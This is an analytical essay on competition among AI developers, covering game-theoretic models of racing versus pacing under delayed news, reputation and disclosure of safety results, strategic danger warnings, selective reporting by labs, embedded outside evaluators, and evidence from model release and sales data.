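When news takes three years to arrive, A will stop at the same time as B, because waiting to check would expose it to too much danger. When news takes one year, the danger is small enough that A would rather wait and check. B reasons in the same way, so they don't stop together. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so both race. When news takes three months, a rational rival would follow soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile, so one firm can lead and the other follow. With this much trust, racing is the only outcome for average lags between about 7 months and 2.3 years.

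The damage occurs only within a narrow range of trust, about 7% to 12% in this example. Slowing down together takes more trust when the technology is less dangerous, because racing is not as bad. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the range would be about 34% to 42%.

The length of the lag changes the outcome mainly when firms trust each other less than they should. If only 8% of firms really were rational, both firms would be rational in fewer than 1% of races, and in nearly all the rest a crazy firm would go on until disaster struck, whatever the lag. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury's objection to a slowdown, which was that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Seeing rivals' actions sooner would not help if that belief is right, and holding it mistakenly could itself cause a race.

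### When danger outlasts development

The firms in *Racing to Ruin* can escape the danger by stopping. In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that stays dangerous after development ends. A firm then compares the growth in its profit with

(increase in the hazard rate per year) / (discount rate + hazard rate)

Suppose that the hazard rate is rising by 0.06 a year, the discount rate is 0.1 and A's profit would grow at 20% a year. If the hazard rate is 0.1 now, the formula gives 30%, which is above 20%, so A stops. If the hazard rate is 1, the formula gives about 5%, which is below 20%, so A carries on. A firm that will probably lose everything anyway has little to lose by increasing the danger. It is therefore easier to limit danger early than late, unless something can bring the danger back down.

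In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety research does that. Danger persists as long as the leading firm's capability is above the safety threshold, but the threshold keeps rising, and firms can pause and resume. Each chooses a speed between 0 and 1. If the firms' capabilities are a and b, firm A earns profit at the rate e^(αa − βb). The rest of this example uses these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
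|---|---|---|
| α | How strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit | 2 |
| β | How strongly its rival's capability lowers its profit | 1 |
| r | Discount rate per unit of time | 3 |
| g | Speed at which the safety threshold rises | 1/2 |
| h | Hazard rate of disaster above the threshold | Varies |

Racing means developing at speed 1 in every situation. Pacing means keeping the technology as advanced as it can safely be. When two firms are level with each other at the threshold, they advance at speed g and so never face danger. If one falls behind, it races to catch up while the leader chooses the best moment to wait for it. If both are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety research catches up.

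### How dangerous must the technology be?

Suppose A and B are level at the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5, so at a discount rate of 3 the future is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 to each. If both race, their profits grow at α − β = 1, but disaster may strike at rate h, so the future is worth 1/(2 + h) to each.

Pacing is at least as good for both when h is 0.5 or more. In general, this lower cutoff is

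(1 − g)(α − β)

This threshold equals the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race. Below it, either firm can do better than pacing by racing forever, whatever the other does, so the two cannot sustain pacing. In that case, the labs' promise to slow down if others did would be false.

If A speeds up while B keeps pacing, A's profit growth rises by more, because B is not taking some of the gain back. The increase is

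(1 − g)α

which is 1 in this example. This is the upper cutoff. Above it, the danger costs A more than the extra growth is worth even if B never responds, so pacing needs no threat to support it. A firm that is ahead would also rather slow down for a while than race, even against a rival that always races.

When h is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. A does best to pace if B paces and would race in response to cheating, but to race if B races whatever A does. For example, when h is 0.9 and A has a lead of 0.1 over a rival that always races, A earns 0.345 if it races straight away and 0.340 if it paces until B catches up and then races, because pacing gives A only a short period of safety and loses it the lead.

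With these cutoffs, firms race at h = 0.4 and a disaster eventually becomes certain, while at h = 1.2 they can pace and avoid disaster entirely. A precaution that made the technology moderately safer could therefore raise the risk by removing the firms' reason to hold back. Faster safety research would instead let firms pace at lower values of h. If the threshold rose at a rate of 3/4 instead of 1/2, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, because a pacing firm would give up less growth.

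Firms also have to start pausing in time. At h = 0.75, two level firms will pause only if they are no more than about 0.04 above the threshold. Beyond that, waiting would expose them to the danger for too long, so they keep racing. Racing firms cover that distance in less than 0.1 units of time.

### The longest lag that allows pacing

When firms can't see each other's capability, they can slow down together only if neither gains by speeding up before the other notices. Suppose each product reaches the market L units of time after a firm develops it, and rivals see it only then. Suppose also that both firms have been going slowly and have agreed, at least tacitly, to race forever if either speeds up.

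Let A secretly start racing. B notices when A's first improved product comes out, and starts racing too, but B's own improved products take another L to reach the market. In between, A enjoys a growing lead. Its profit grows at α − βg = 1.5, and discounting and danger reduce its value at 3 + h. If B never responded, cheating would be worth 1/(1.5 + h). Once B's faster products arrive, the future is worth only 1/(2 + h) for each unit of A's current profit. A's total gain from cheating is a weighted average of the two:

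(1 − w) / (1.5 + h) + w / (2 + h), where w = e^(−(1.5 + h)L)

The weight w is the importance of the period after B's response, seen from the start. A longer lag makes it smaller.

Pacing is worth 0.4. Setting the two equal gives

e^(−(1.5 + h)L) = 0.8(1 − h)(2 + h)

and therefore a longest lag of

L = −ln[0.8(1 − h)(2 + h)] / (1.5 + h)

| Hazard rate h | Both race | Both pace | A cheats and B never responds | Longest lag |
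|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.61 |

Firms can keep pacing despite longer lags when the technology is more dangerous, because danger makes cheating less profitable. A firm whose rival never responded would gain 19% by cheating at h = 0.6 but only 4% at h = 0.9, where a disaster would probably cut its lead short. Greater danger also makes the race that follows worse for the cheating firm, while the value of pacing stays the same because pacing firms face no danger. The longest lag at which firms can keep pacing is zero at h = 0.5 and grows without limit as h approaches 1.

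The lags in the table are hard to convert into months because the discount rate is 3 per unit of time. If that unit were a year, firms would value next year's profit at only 5% of this year's. If firms instead discounted at 10% a year, the unit would be 30 years and the three lags would run from about 3 to 18 years, but a firm's own progress would then raise its profit by only 7% a year.

Other values give lags that look more relevant to AI companies. Suppose firms discount at 10% a year, and racing multiplies a firm's profit by 2.7 in a year if its rival stands still (α = 1). A racing rival would take away almost all of that gain (β = 0.95), and g is still 1/2. The longest lag at which firms can still pace together is then 7 weeks at a hazard rate of 0.03 a year, 7 months at 0.05 and 19 months at 0.1. These values are also illustrative, but they suggest that a few months' delay in seeing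 a rival's work could determine whether firms pace or race.

Shortening the lag never makes pacing harder in this model, whereas it could prevent a joint stop in *Racing to Ruin*. A firm that stopped in that model could not start again if its rival turned out to be crazy, so it had good reason to check first. In this model, firms know their rivals are rational, and a firm that has slowed down can speed up again. But Fudenberg and Koh show that two level firms may both race whatever the lag, because if one slowed down alone, the other would still create the same danger.

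### More firms, unknown danger and false alarms

Both models have two firms, but several companies in more than one country are developing advanced AI. With instant news, the limit in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of firms. Slow news probably causes more trouble when there are more firms. If four rivals each hear of A's stop independently, the last to hear takes about twice as long, on average, as a single rival would. If A thinks each rival is 80% likely to be rational, the probability that all four are rational is only 41%.

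Quartz (2026) reports a similar view from Anthropic, which said in June that a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. The trust this requires may be scarce, as China called the American proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

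The firms in both models also know how dangerous the technology is. If A believed that h was 0.9 and B believed that it was 0.4, B would race even if A offered to pace. Firms must also agree on where the safety threshold lies, or one firm's ordinary progress will look like cheating to the other. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who hopes that labs will slow down voluntarily until they have established shared safety bars. AI companies therefore still have to create a threshold that they can all see.

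These firms care about a disaster only because it would destroy their profits. Suppose h is 0.9 but half of all disasters harm the public and leave both firms in business. The firms would then act as if h were 0.45, which is below the lower cutoff, and would race. The models therefore fit a catastrophe that ends the whole industry better than one that mostly harms outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about those outsiders would find it easier to pace.

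Finally, both models allow news to arrive late but assume it is always accurate. If firms had agreed to race forever after any cheating, one false report would start a race that neither wanted. They could wait for a second report before responding, but that would give a firm that really is cheating more time before its rival responds.

*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) shows that sufficiently patient players can still cooperate when news of each other's actions is slightly unreliable and arrives after random delays. However, its players keep meeting, whereas a disaster can end a race permanently. *Catastrophe and Cooperation* (Heijnen and Dam, 2018) studies climate negotiations between countries and finds that patience no longer guarantees cooperation when a catastrophe can end the game.

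A firm may also benefit from a new capability long before its rivals see it. In the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a capability earns nothing and poses no danger until the firm deploys it. But *Pacing the Frontier* says that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. A lab could use an unreleased system to build the next one, so its lead might grow faster during the lag than the model allows. Pacing would then require shorter lags than those calculated above, perhaps by having outside evaluators work inside the labs and report on systems before their release.

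## What happens when claims about quality cannot be checked?

A firm that cannot show its safety work to rivals usually cannot show it to customers either. Firm A can tell delivery companies that its vans brake reliably, but Firm B can tell them the same thing without testing its vans. Customers then have to rely on A's wish to protect its reputation.

Suppose safety work costs A 1 per period, and customers who trust A pay 0.2 per period more than the safe software costs to make and test. If A skips the work for one period, it saves 1, but customers may find out and never buy from it again. If A values each period's profit at 0.9 times the profit of the period before, the future premiums it could lose are worth

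0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.2 × 9 = 1.8

A keeps paying for safety if

chance of detection × future premium lost ≥ cost saved

At a detection chance of 0.5, A's expected loss from being caught is 0.9, which is less than it gains by cheating, so it cheats. At 0.6 the expected loss is 1.08, which is more than the gain, so it does not. Klein and Leffler (1981) explain in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that the premium is essential because a firm whose price only covers its costs has nothing to lose by cheating.

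Racing makes reputation less valuable. Suppose B also has a 10% chance each period of releasing a better product and taking A's customers, however honest A has been. A's future premiums are then worth 0.85, and A cheats even if it is certain to be caught. At a detection chance of 0.6, the premium needed to keep A honest rises from 0.19 to 0.39. This matters for AI companies, whose models may earn money for only a short time.

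Reputation also protects customers much better from common faults than from rare disasters. If skipping a precaution causes an accident once in 1,000 periods, and only an accident would reveal the omission, customers would have to pay a premium of 111 times the cost of the precaution to keep A from skipping it.

### Why firms don't publish everything they can prove

Firm A could instead publish proof, such as braking test results certified by an outside laboratory. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that if proof is free and every firm has it, even firms with poor results should publish.

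Suppose firms' test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. If no firm published its score, customers would expect a score of 50, so every firm above 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then expect a silent firm to have scored 25, so every firm above 25 would publish. This would continue until only the worst firm had any reason to stay silent.

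Low-scoring firms stay silent if publishing is expensive. If certification costs the equivalent of 10 points, a firm that scored 20 is left with the equivalent of 10 after paying for it. When every firm below 20 stays silent, customers expect a silent firm to have scored 10, so a firm that scored 20 does equally well either way, and firms that scored less do better by not publishing.

It also stops early if customers don't know whether a firm has any results, a case that Dye (1985) analysed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose only half of firms have run the test. For every 100 untested firms, which would score 50 on average, there are t tested firms hiding scores below some cutoff t. The cutoff is where a firm's score equals the average of all the silent firms:

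t = (100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t)

The solution is about 41, so tested firms hide any score below that, and customers cannot tell the firms hiding a score from those that never ran the test.

A law requiring firms to publish every result might discourage testing. In the example, a firm gains 17 points on average by testing if it can hide a bad score, but nothing if it must publish every score, because good and bad scores cancel out.

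### Can a price show that a product is safe?

Customers may also infer from A's price how safe its product is. In *Product Safety* (1995), Daughety and Reinganum show that whether a high or a low price indicates safety depends on who pays for accidents.

Suppose a firm that customers believe to be safe can sell 10 − p software licences at a price of p. Safe software costs 1 more per licence to make. Unsafe software causes an average of 4 in damage per licence, which the firm and the customer share. An unsafe firm that admits it is unsafe can earn 9 regardless of how the damage is split, because customers subtract their share from what they are willing to pay. To prove that it is safe, a firm must charge a price at which an unsafe firm pretending to be safe would earn no more than 9.

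| Share of damage the firm pays | Price that proves safety | Licences sold | Safe firm's profit | Unsafe firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.95 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 3.35 | 6.6 | 15.6 | 9.0 |
| 100% | 5.50 | 4.5 | 20.3 | 9.0 |

When firms pay for little of the damage, an unsafe licence is cheaper to supply than a safe one, so an unsafe firm loses more by giving up sales. A safe firm can prove that it is safe only by charging so much that it sells almost nothing. It then earns less than an unsafe firm, so no firm would spend money on becoming safe.

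When firms pay half of the damages, each unsafe licence costs its maker 2, so copying a low price that attracts many customers is too expensive for an unsafe firm. When firms pay all of the damages, customers no longer care how safe the software is, and the safe firm can charge its normal price.

Liability therefore helps both by making unsafe firms pay for accidents and by making safety cheaper to prove. But customers need to know a good deal about firms' costs to infer safety from the price, and they can't infer anything from it about harm to pedestrians unless the firm or its customers have to pay for that harm.

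### When a safety warning speeds up a rival

Rivals also read what a firm publishes, and they may care more about how advanced the firm is than about whether its product is safe. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the flaws. Ding notes that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing" and that OpenAI soon expanded its own access programme for cyber defenders. The public record cannot show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

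In Ding's model, lab A privately learns how advanced its research is and whether it has proof of a dangerous capability. If it has proof, it can publish a warning, which lets outsiders reduce the danger. Rival B then decides whether to accelerate its research. The warning is true and contains no technical details, but it is also evidence that A has made progress, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced labs.

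The danger gives B a reason to be careful, but A's progress also gives it a reason to hurry if B can still catch up. Suppose 70% of labs with dangerous findings are advanced, and B accelerates if it thinks A is more than 50% likely to be advanced. If every lab had to publish its findings, B would accelerate after every warning.

But when warnings are voluntary, advanced labs have more reason to keep quiet. Suppose an advanced lab loses 2 if B accelerates, and any other lab loses 1. A lab gains b from reporting, which includes its own protection from an accident and any outside reward, but also loses a random amount c between 0 and 5. If B accelerates with probability x, an advanced lab reports when c is below b − 2x, and any other lab reports when c is below b − x.

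For b = 1.1, B cannot always accelerate in equilibrium, because then no advanced lab would report and B would have no reason to hurry. Nor can it never accelerate, because then 70% of warnings would come from advanced labs. B must be indifferent, which requires half of all warnings to come from advanced labs:

0.7 × (b − 2x) = 0.3 × (b − x), and therefore x = b / 2.75

The next table uses this result and the safety figures from Ding's example, in which a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and B's acceleration raises it by 4.

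| Benefit from reporting | Advanced labs that warn | Other labs that warn | Chance that B accelerates after a warning | Average change in accident risk per dangerous finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 6% | 14% | 40% | −0.12 points |
| 1.65 | 9% | 21% | 60% | −0.08 points |
| 2.20 | 12% | 28% | 80% | +0.03 points |

Raising the benefit from 1.1 to 1.65 produces 50% more warnings, but B also reacts to each one more often, so acceleration becomes 2.25 times as common. B's belief that a lab that warns is advanced stays at 50% throughout. A government that paid for warnings and then checked only whether they were accurate, or what sort of lab sent them, would not notice that it had intensified the race. (Ding shows that the belief would rise slightly if rivals differed in how costly it is for them to accelerate.)

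Rewards for warnings are therefore useful only up to a point. Without an outside reward, a lab in Ding's model warns only if it expects the warning to lower its own losses from an accident. The accident threatens both labs, so these voluntary warnings always reduce the risk. A warning may not reduce the risk if the lab issues it for publicity, or if it protects the lab's own users while B's acceleration endangers other people.

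In this example, accident risk falls much more if labs can also report to defenders without B knowing. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers accident risk by 2 points instead of 3 and is worth 1.4 to the lab instead of 1.65. An advanced lab loses 0.25 by reporting confidentially but avoids the loss of 2 it would suffer if B accelerated. If B accelerated after more than 12.5% of public warnings, every advanced lab would report confidentially, and public warnings would no longer be a sign of progress. B therefore accelerates after 12.5% of public warnings instead of 60%, more labs report, and the average fall in accident risk grows from 0.08 points to 0.67.

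That benefit depends on the confidential reports staying secret and on rivals reacting to news of progress. Ding's best evidence that rivals react is OpenAI's own account of its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI began a special effort within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Because the rumours were about mathematics, this supports only the part of the model in which news of progress makes a rival hurry.

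### News that discourages a rival

A firm can also give up when it learns that a rival is ahead. Ding contrasts the model with *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* by Kocourek and Kováč (2026), who work out when revealed progress discourages a rival from continuing. In an earlier paper with the same title, Kocourek (2021) shows how both reactions can occur in one race.

Two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. At any time, a firm can choose a higher hazard rate of success by spending more. Take a patent worth 1, a discount rate of 0.1 and a running cost of half the square of the hazard rate. When firms can see each other's progress, a firm's effort depends on how many breakthroughs each has made:

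| B's own progress | B's effort if A has no breakthrough | B's effort if A has one |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| One breakthrough | 0.47 | 0.70 |

A's success discourages B if B is a step behind, because B is now less likely to win. If B is level with A, B works harder, because either firm could win at any moment and B has a lot to lose.

When progress is secret, A has to guess how its rival will react. Kocourek finds that a firm announces a breakthrough immediately only if research is slow, because its rival will then probably stay behind for a long time. If research is fast, neither firm announces. At intermediate speeds, each firm would rather the other announced first, so each waits. Once one firm has announced, the other always keeps its breakthrough secret, because announcing it would only make the first firm work harder.

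Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, finds that a leader may publish results even though they help its rival, because publishing shows the leader's commitment to the project and may persuade the rival to quit. In a model by Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), announcing a success deters a follower unless it makes her too optimistic about her own chances. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing their discoveries.

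All of this assumes that an announcement comes with proof. Without proof, a firm would be tempted to claim a breakthrough it didn't have if that would make its rivals give up, and to understate its progress if the truth would make them speed up. What it reports also depends on other audiences, since it may want to impress investors while appearing harmless to regulators.

Firms can avoid some of this by deciding what to publish before they have anything to hide. Baik and Kim (2025) study two firms that choose in advance whether to commit to disclosing their research investments. According to Ding, both firms choose to commit, whether they compete on quantity or on price. But the commitment covers only research spending, so a firm could honor it and still hide a bad safety test.

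### False claims, selective claims and faulty measures

Misreporting means publishing a claim about capability or safety that differs from what the firm knows or would find if it looked. The claim may be false, it may be true but selected from results the firm otherwise keeps private, or it may rest on a measurement that doesn't capture what readers want to know. AI companies have made all three kinds of claim, and a check that catches one kind can miss the others.

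A firm can make a false claim about quality while believing it. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover those contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026, and that the company disclosed this in August 2026. Any statement during that time that the filters covered all use of the models would have been false, even if everyone at Anthropic believed it. An outside reader could not have discovered the gap, but someone inside the company with access to its systems could have.

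Selective reporting can mislead even when every published score is genuine. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

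If all 27 versions had been equally good, the luckiest would have scored about two standard errors above its true quality. With a standard error of 10 ranking points, that is a gain of about 20 points from luck alone. A company allowed to submit only one version would gain nothing on average. Checking the published score would not reveal the problem, because the other 26 scores were not published.

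SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that companies used to compare their models, is an example of a faulty measure. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates scores, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. A company could report its full results honestly and still tell customers little about how well its model writes code.

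Keeping test questions secret stops models from memorising them but does not ensure that the questions measure what customers need. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI companies, 51 groups of customers and a series of benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score). The benchmarks put more weight on reasoning and coding than customers do. Companies use their scores to learn what each benchmark rewards, and customers choose partly by score.

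When the simulated benchmarks' questions and weightings are kept secret, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction shrinks for most benchmarks but widens for a few. Dave and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for others to test, because they themselves chose the mismatch between benchmarks and customers.

#### How fast is Anthropic's research?

Companies also publish reports assessing the dangers of their own models. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that Anthropic gave to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".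 METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that calling the speed-up about 2 would have been more informative than calling it less than 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk they posed was low.

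The public statement may well have been true, so this looks more like a selective claim than a false one. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but saying "not yet 2" instead of "about 2" places the company below a threshold. The public did not hear the doubt expressed in the private version. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), for example, told investors that the company did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast.

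METR published its own estimate of the acceleration on the same day as its review, but that estimate cannot show that the August claim was wrong because the two measure different things. METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving by October than between March 2024 and October 2025, while Anthropic's claim was about how much AI was speeding up its research in the summer. METR's central figure is also about 2, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other labs' models.

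Anthropic's motive is also unclear. A lab would play down its progress if it feared being chased, as in Ding's model, if it wanted to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy, or if it was being cautious about an uncertain number. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR raised a different objection to an earlier risk report, from February 2026. It objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

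### Evaluators inside the labs

METR could compare the public and private versions only because Anthropic let it read both. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

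These arrangements give evaluators more freedom than METR had for its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came in between. Work on it began in August, before Anthropic announced the new terms.

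| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review at Anthropic | The internal version of the risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR's November assessment at Anthropic | Internal data on models, computing power and staff; employee surveys; about 15 interviews | Redact anything that is not public |
| Six METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
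| Four organisations embedded at OpenAI | Whatever falls within the scope agreed with each | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

A right to interfere does not always matter in practice. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. In November, Anthropic did not object to METR publishing its main conclusions about risk, but it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

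That explanation is reasonable. The redactions may stop rivals from copying Anthropic's methods, but they do less to hide its progress. Rivals still learned that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead. In Ding's model, a rival that receives such news accelerates if it thinks it can catch up.

Redaction hides much of the reasoning from other readers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. It would help the public judge how much faster AI research could become, but it might also show a competitor where to put its engineers.

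A reader cannot tell from a blacked-out paragraph whether the company is hiding a trade secret or bad news, just as customers cannot tell an untested firm from one hiding a bad test result. METR's terms reduce this problem by allowing it to say whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A company that hid the evidence behind an unwelcome finding would still have to let readers know that the evidence existed.

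Readers must then trust the evaluator instead of the company. The evaluator also has a reputation to protect, and it may have reasons to be lenient. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators can face a conflict of interest when the companies they evaluate pay them or buy services from them. Even an unpaid evaluator might hesitate to publish something that could make it lose access. METR also could not check everything itself in November because, as Lorica notes, it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

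A regulator could read the full evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the unredacted assessment and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. Ding suggests requiring labs to give an oversight body or outside evaluator confidential records of all their safety evaluations. The reviewer could then compare the records with what labs published, which would catch a lab that reported one good result out of 27. Labs would have less reason to resist such a rule if they trusted the regulator to keep those records from their rivals.

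## How well do the models predict release dates?

A theory of racing can be tested against five features of release dates: how often each firm releases, how long it waits after a rival's release, whether releases cluster more than they would by chance, how often the leading firm changes, and whether firms release sooner when competition increases.

A theory can get these patterns right without predicting release dates. Suppose a forecaster knows that a company releases an average of five major models a year. If the releases come at random times, the chance that the next one arrives within a month is 34%. To predict the date more precisely, the forecaster would have to know how close the next model is to being ready, which companies keep secret. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes people searching an OpenAI employee's post for hints about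 the next model, and some turning to numerology.

### How quickly a model loses its customers

The most detailed evidence comes from sales. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) use archived web pages to reconstruct weekly sales of 358 AI model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major company and can switch between them by changing one line of text. Each version is a fixed set of trained weights, so its capability does not change after release. They call a version "frontier" if it was among the most capable tenth of those on sale when it entered the market.

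The median frontier version loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of the end of its first month, and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival companies take about four fifths of the lost share, and price cuts account for almost none of it. The market grew so fast that the typical version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less in dollars, but a company that stopped releasing new versions would soon have had a very small share of it.

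Zhang and colleagues estimate that a version one standard deviation more capable than another sells about 15 times as much, if the two are otherwise alike. The natural logarithm of a version's share should then fall each year by

sensitivity to capability × (1 − own share) × yearly progress of the frontier = 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 = 2.78

This would leave a version with 6% of its original share after a year. A separate calculation, based on which products gained the lost share, gives a fall of 2.56, which would leave 8%.

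The formula also predicts how the decline varies between uses. A frontier version loses half its share in nine weeks in programming, where buyers care most about capability, and in 37 weeks in trivia. Zhang and colleagues used demand estimates from before May 2025 to predict the decline of versions released later. Their predictions were about right on average across twelve uses but badly wrong for translation, where versions did not lose share at all. OpenRouter's customers also switch more easily than large companies with long contracts.

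This is a success for the theory, but it concerns sales rather than release dates. The formula takes rivals' progress as given and calculates what happens to a firm that makes no progress.

### A game of monthly releases

Zhang and colleagues predict releases with a model of two identical firms. The research frontier advances at a steady pace, and both firms can draw on it. Each month, each firm either pays a fixed cost to release a version at the frontier or keeps selling its old one. Customers then choose between the two firms and a free alternative according to the estimated demand.

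Suppose firm A's version is two months old and firm B has just released. Under the game's formulas, releasing now would raise A's share of the market from 31% to 42%. At the game's profit margin of 60%, each month of that extra share is worth 0.56% of the market's annual revenue. If a release costs 0.6% of that revenue, A recovers the cost in just over a month. A would gain slightly more share by releasing if B's version were also two months old, so the firms do better by taking turns.

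The table compares the game's predictions with what happened on OpenRouter over 116 weeks. The prediction in the last row follows from the spacing of releases in the game.

| | Release costs 0.4–0.8% of annual revenue | Release costs 4–6% | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases per firm each year | 4 to 6 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 3.6 for Anthropic |
| Typical wait after a rival's release | 1 to 2 months | 5 to 6 months | 1 week for Anthropic |
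| Changes of leader each year | 8 to 12 | 2.4 to 3 | 4.9 |
| Time that the more successful firm leads | 50% to 67% | 50% to 75% | 91% |

The predicted pace of four to six releases a year is about right. Zhang and colleagues say it matches the leading developers. Anthropic, which usually had the most revenue on the marketplace, released 8 of the 30 frontier versions, or 3.6 a year. If two other companies had released the remaining 22, each would have averaged 4.9 a year.

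The game's prediction of how often developers release models depends on the cost of a release, which nobody has measured precisely. Zhang and colleagues put it between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent of the frontier developers' combined annual revenue. Across that range, the predicted pace varies from six releases a year to fewer than two. We can therefore use the observed pace to find the cost that makes the game fit, but it is a weak test of the game.

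At costs of 1% to 3%, the game has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each firm follows a definite plan. Whenever one firm adjusts its plan, the other wants to change too, so the calculation never settles. There should still be an equilibrium in which firms choose their dates partly at random, but the paper does not calculate it. In that equilibrium, even a forecaster who knew everything about both firms could give only probabilities for the release dates.

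A simpler rule in the same paper predicts the pace of releases much less accurately. Under this rule, a single firm waits until the extra profit from further improvement no longer justifies the delay, assuming that its next release is its last and that its rivals don't improve. With the paper's estimates and a discount rate of about 10% a year, a firm with 27% of the market would wait more than a year and a half. In the game, firms release rapidly because their rivals keep improving and because they can release again themselves.

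#### Who is in the lead?

In the game, the number of lead changes follows from the number of releases. Each new version is better than everything on sale, so every release takes the lead, and the lead changes twice as often as each firm releases. On the marketplace, the company with the most weekly revenue changed only 11 times in 116 weeks. Anthropic led in 106 of those weeks, so most of the changes began or ended a brief interruption in its lead.

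The game cannot explain this because its firms are identical and its customers care only about capability. Real customers may stay with a company when they change models. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of revenue on the marketplace in early 2025. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing its next model, although rivals also released models in those weeks.

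The lead in capability changes more often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, changed 17 times after February 2024, and that leaders held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the same data in July 2026, which puts the rate at about seven changes a year, close to the game's eight to twelve.

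But this counts models, not companies. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models since September 2024 begins with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, then Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro. Only two of the four changes of lead in that sequence were from one company to another.

### Does one week after a rival mean anything?

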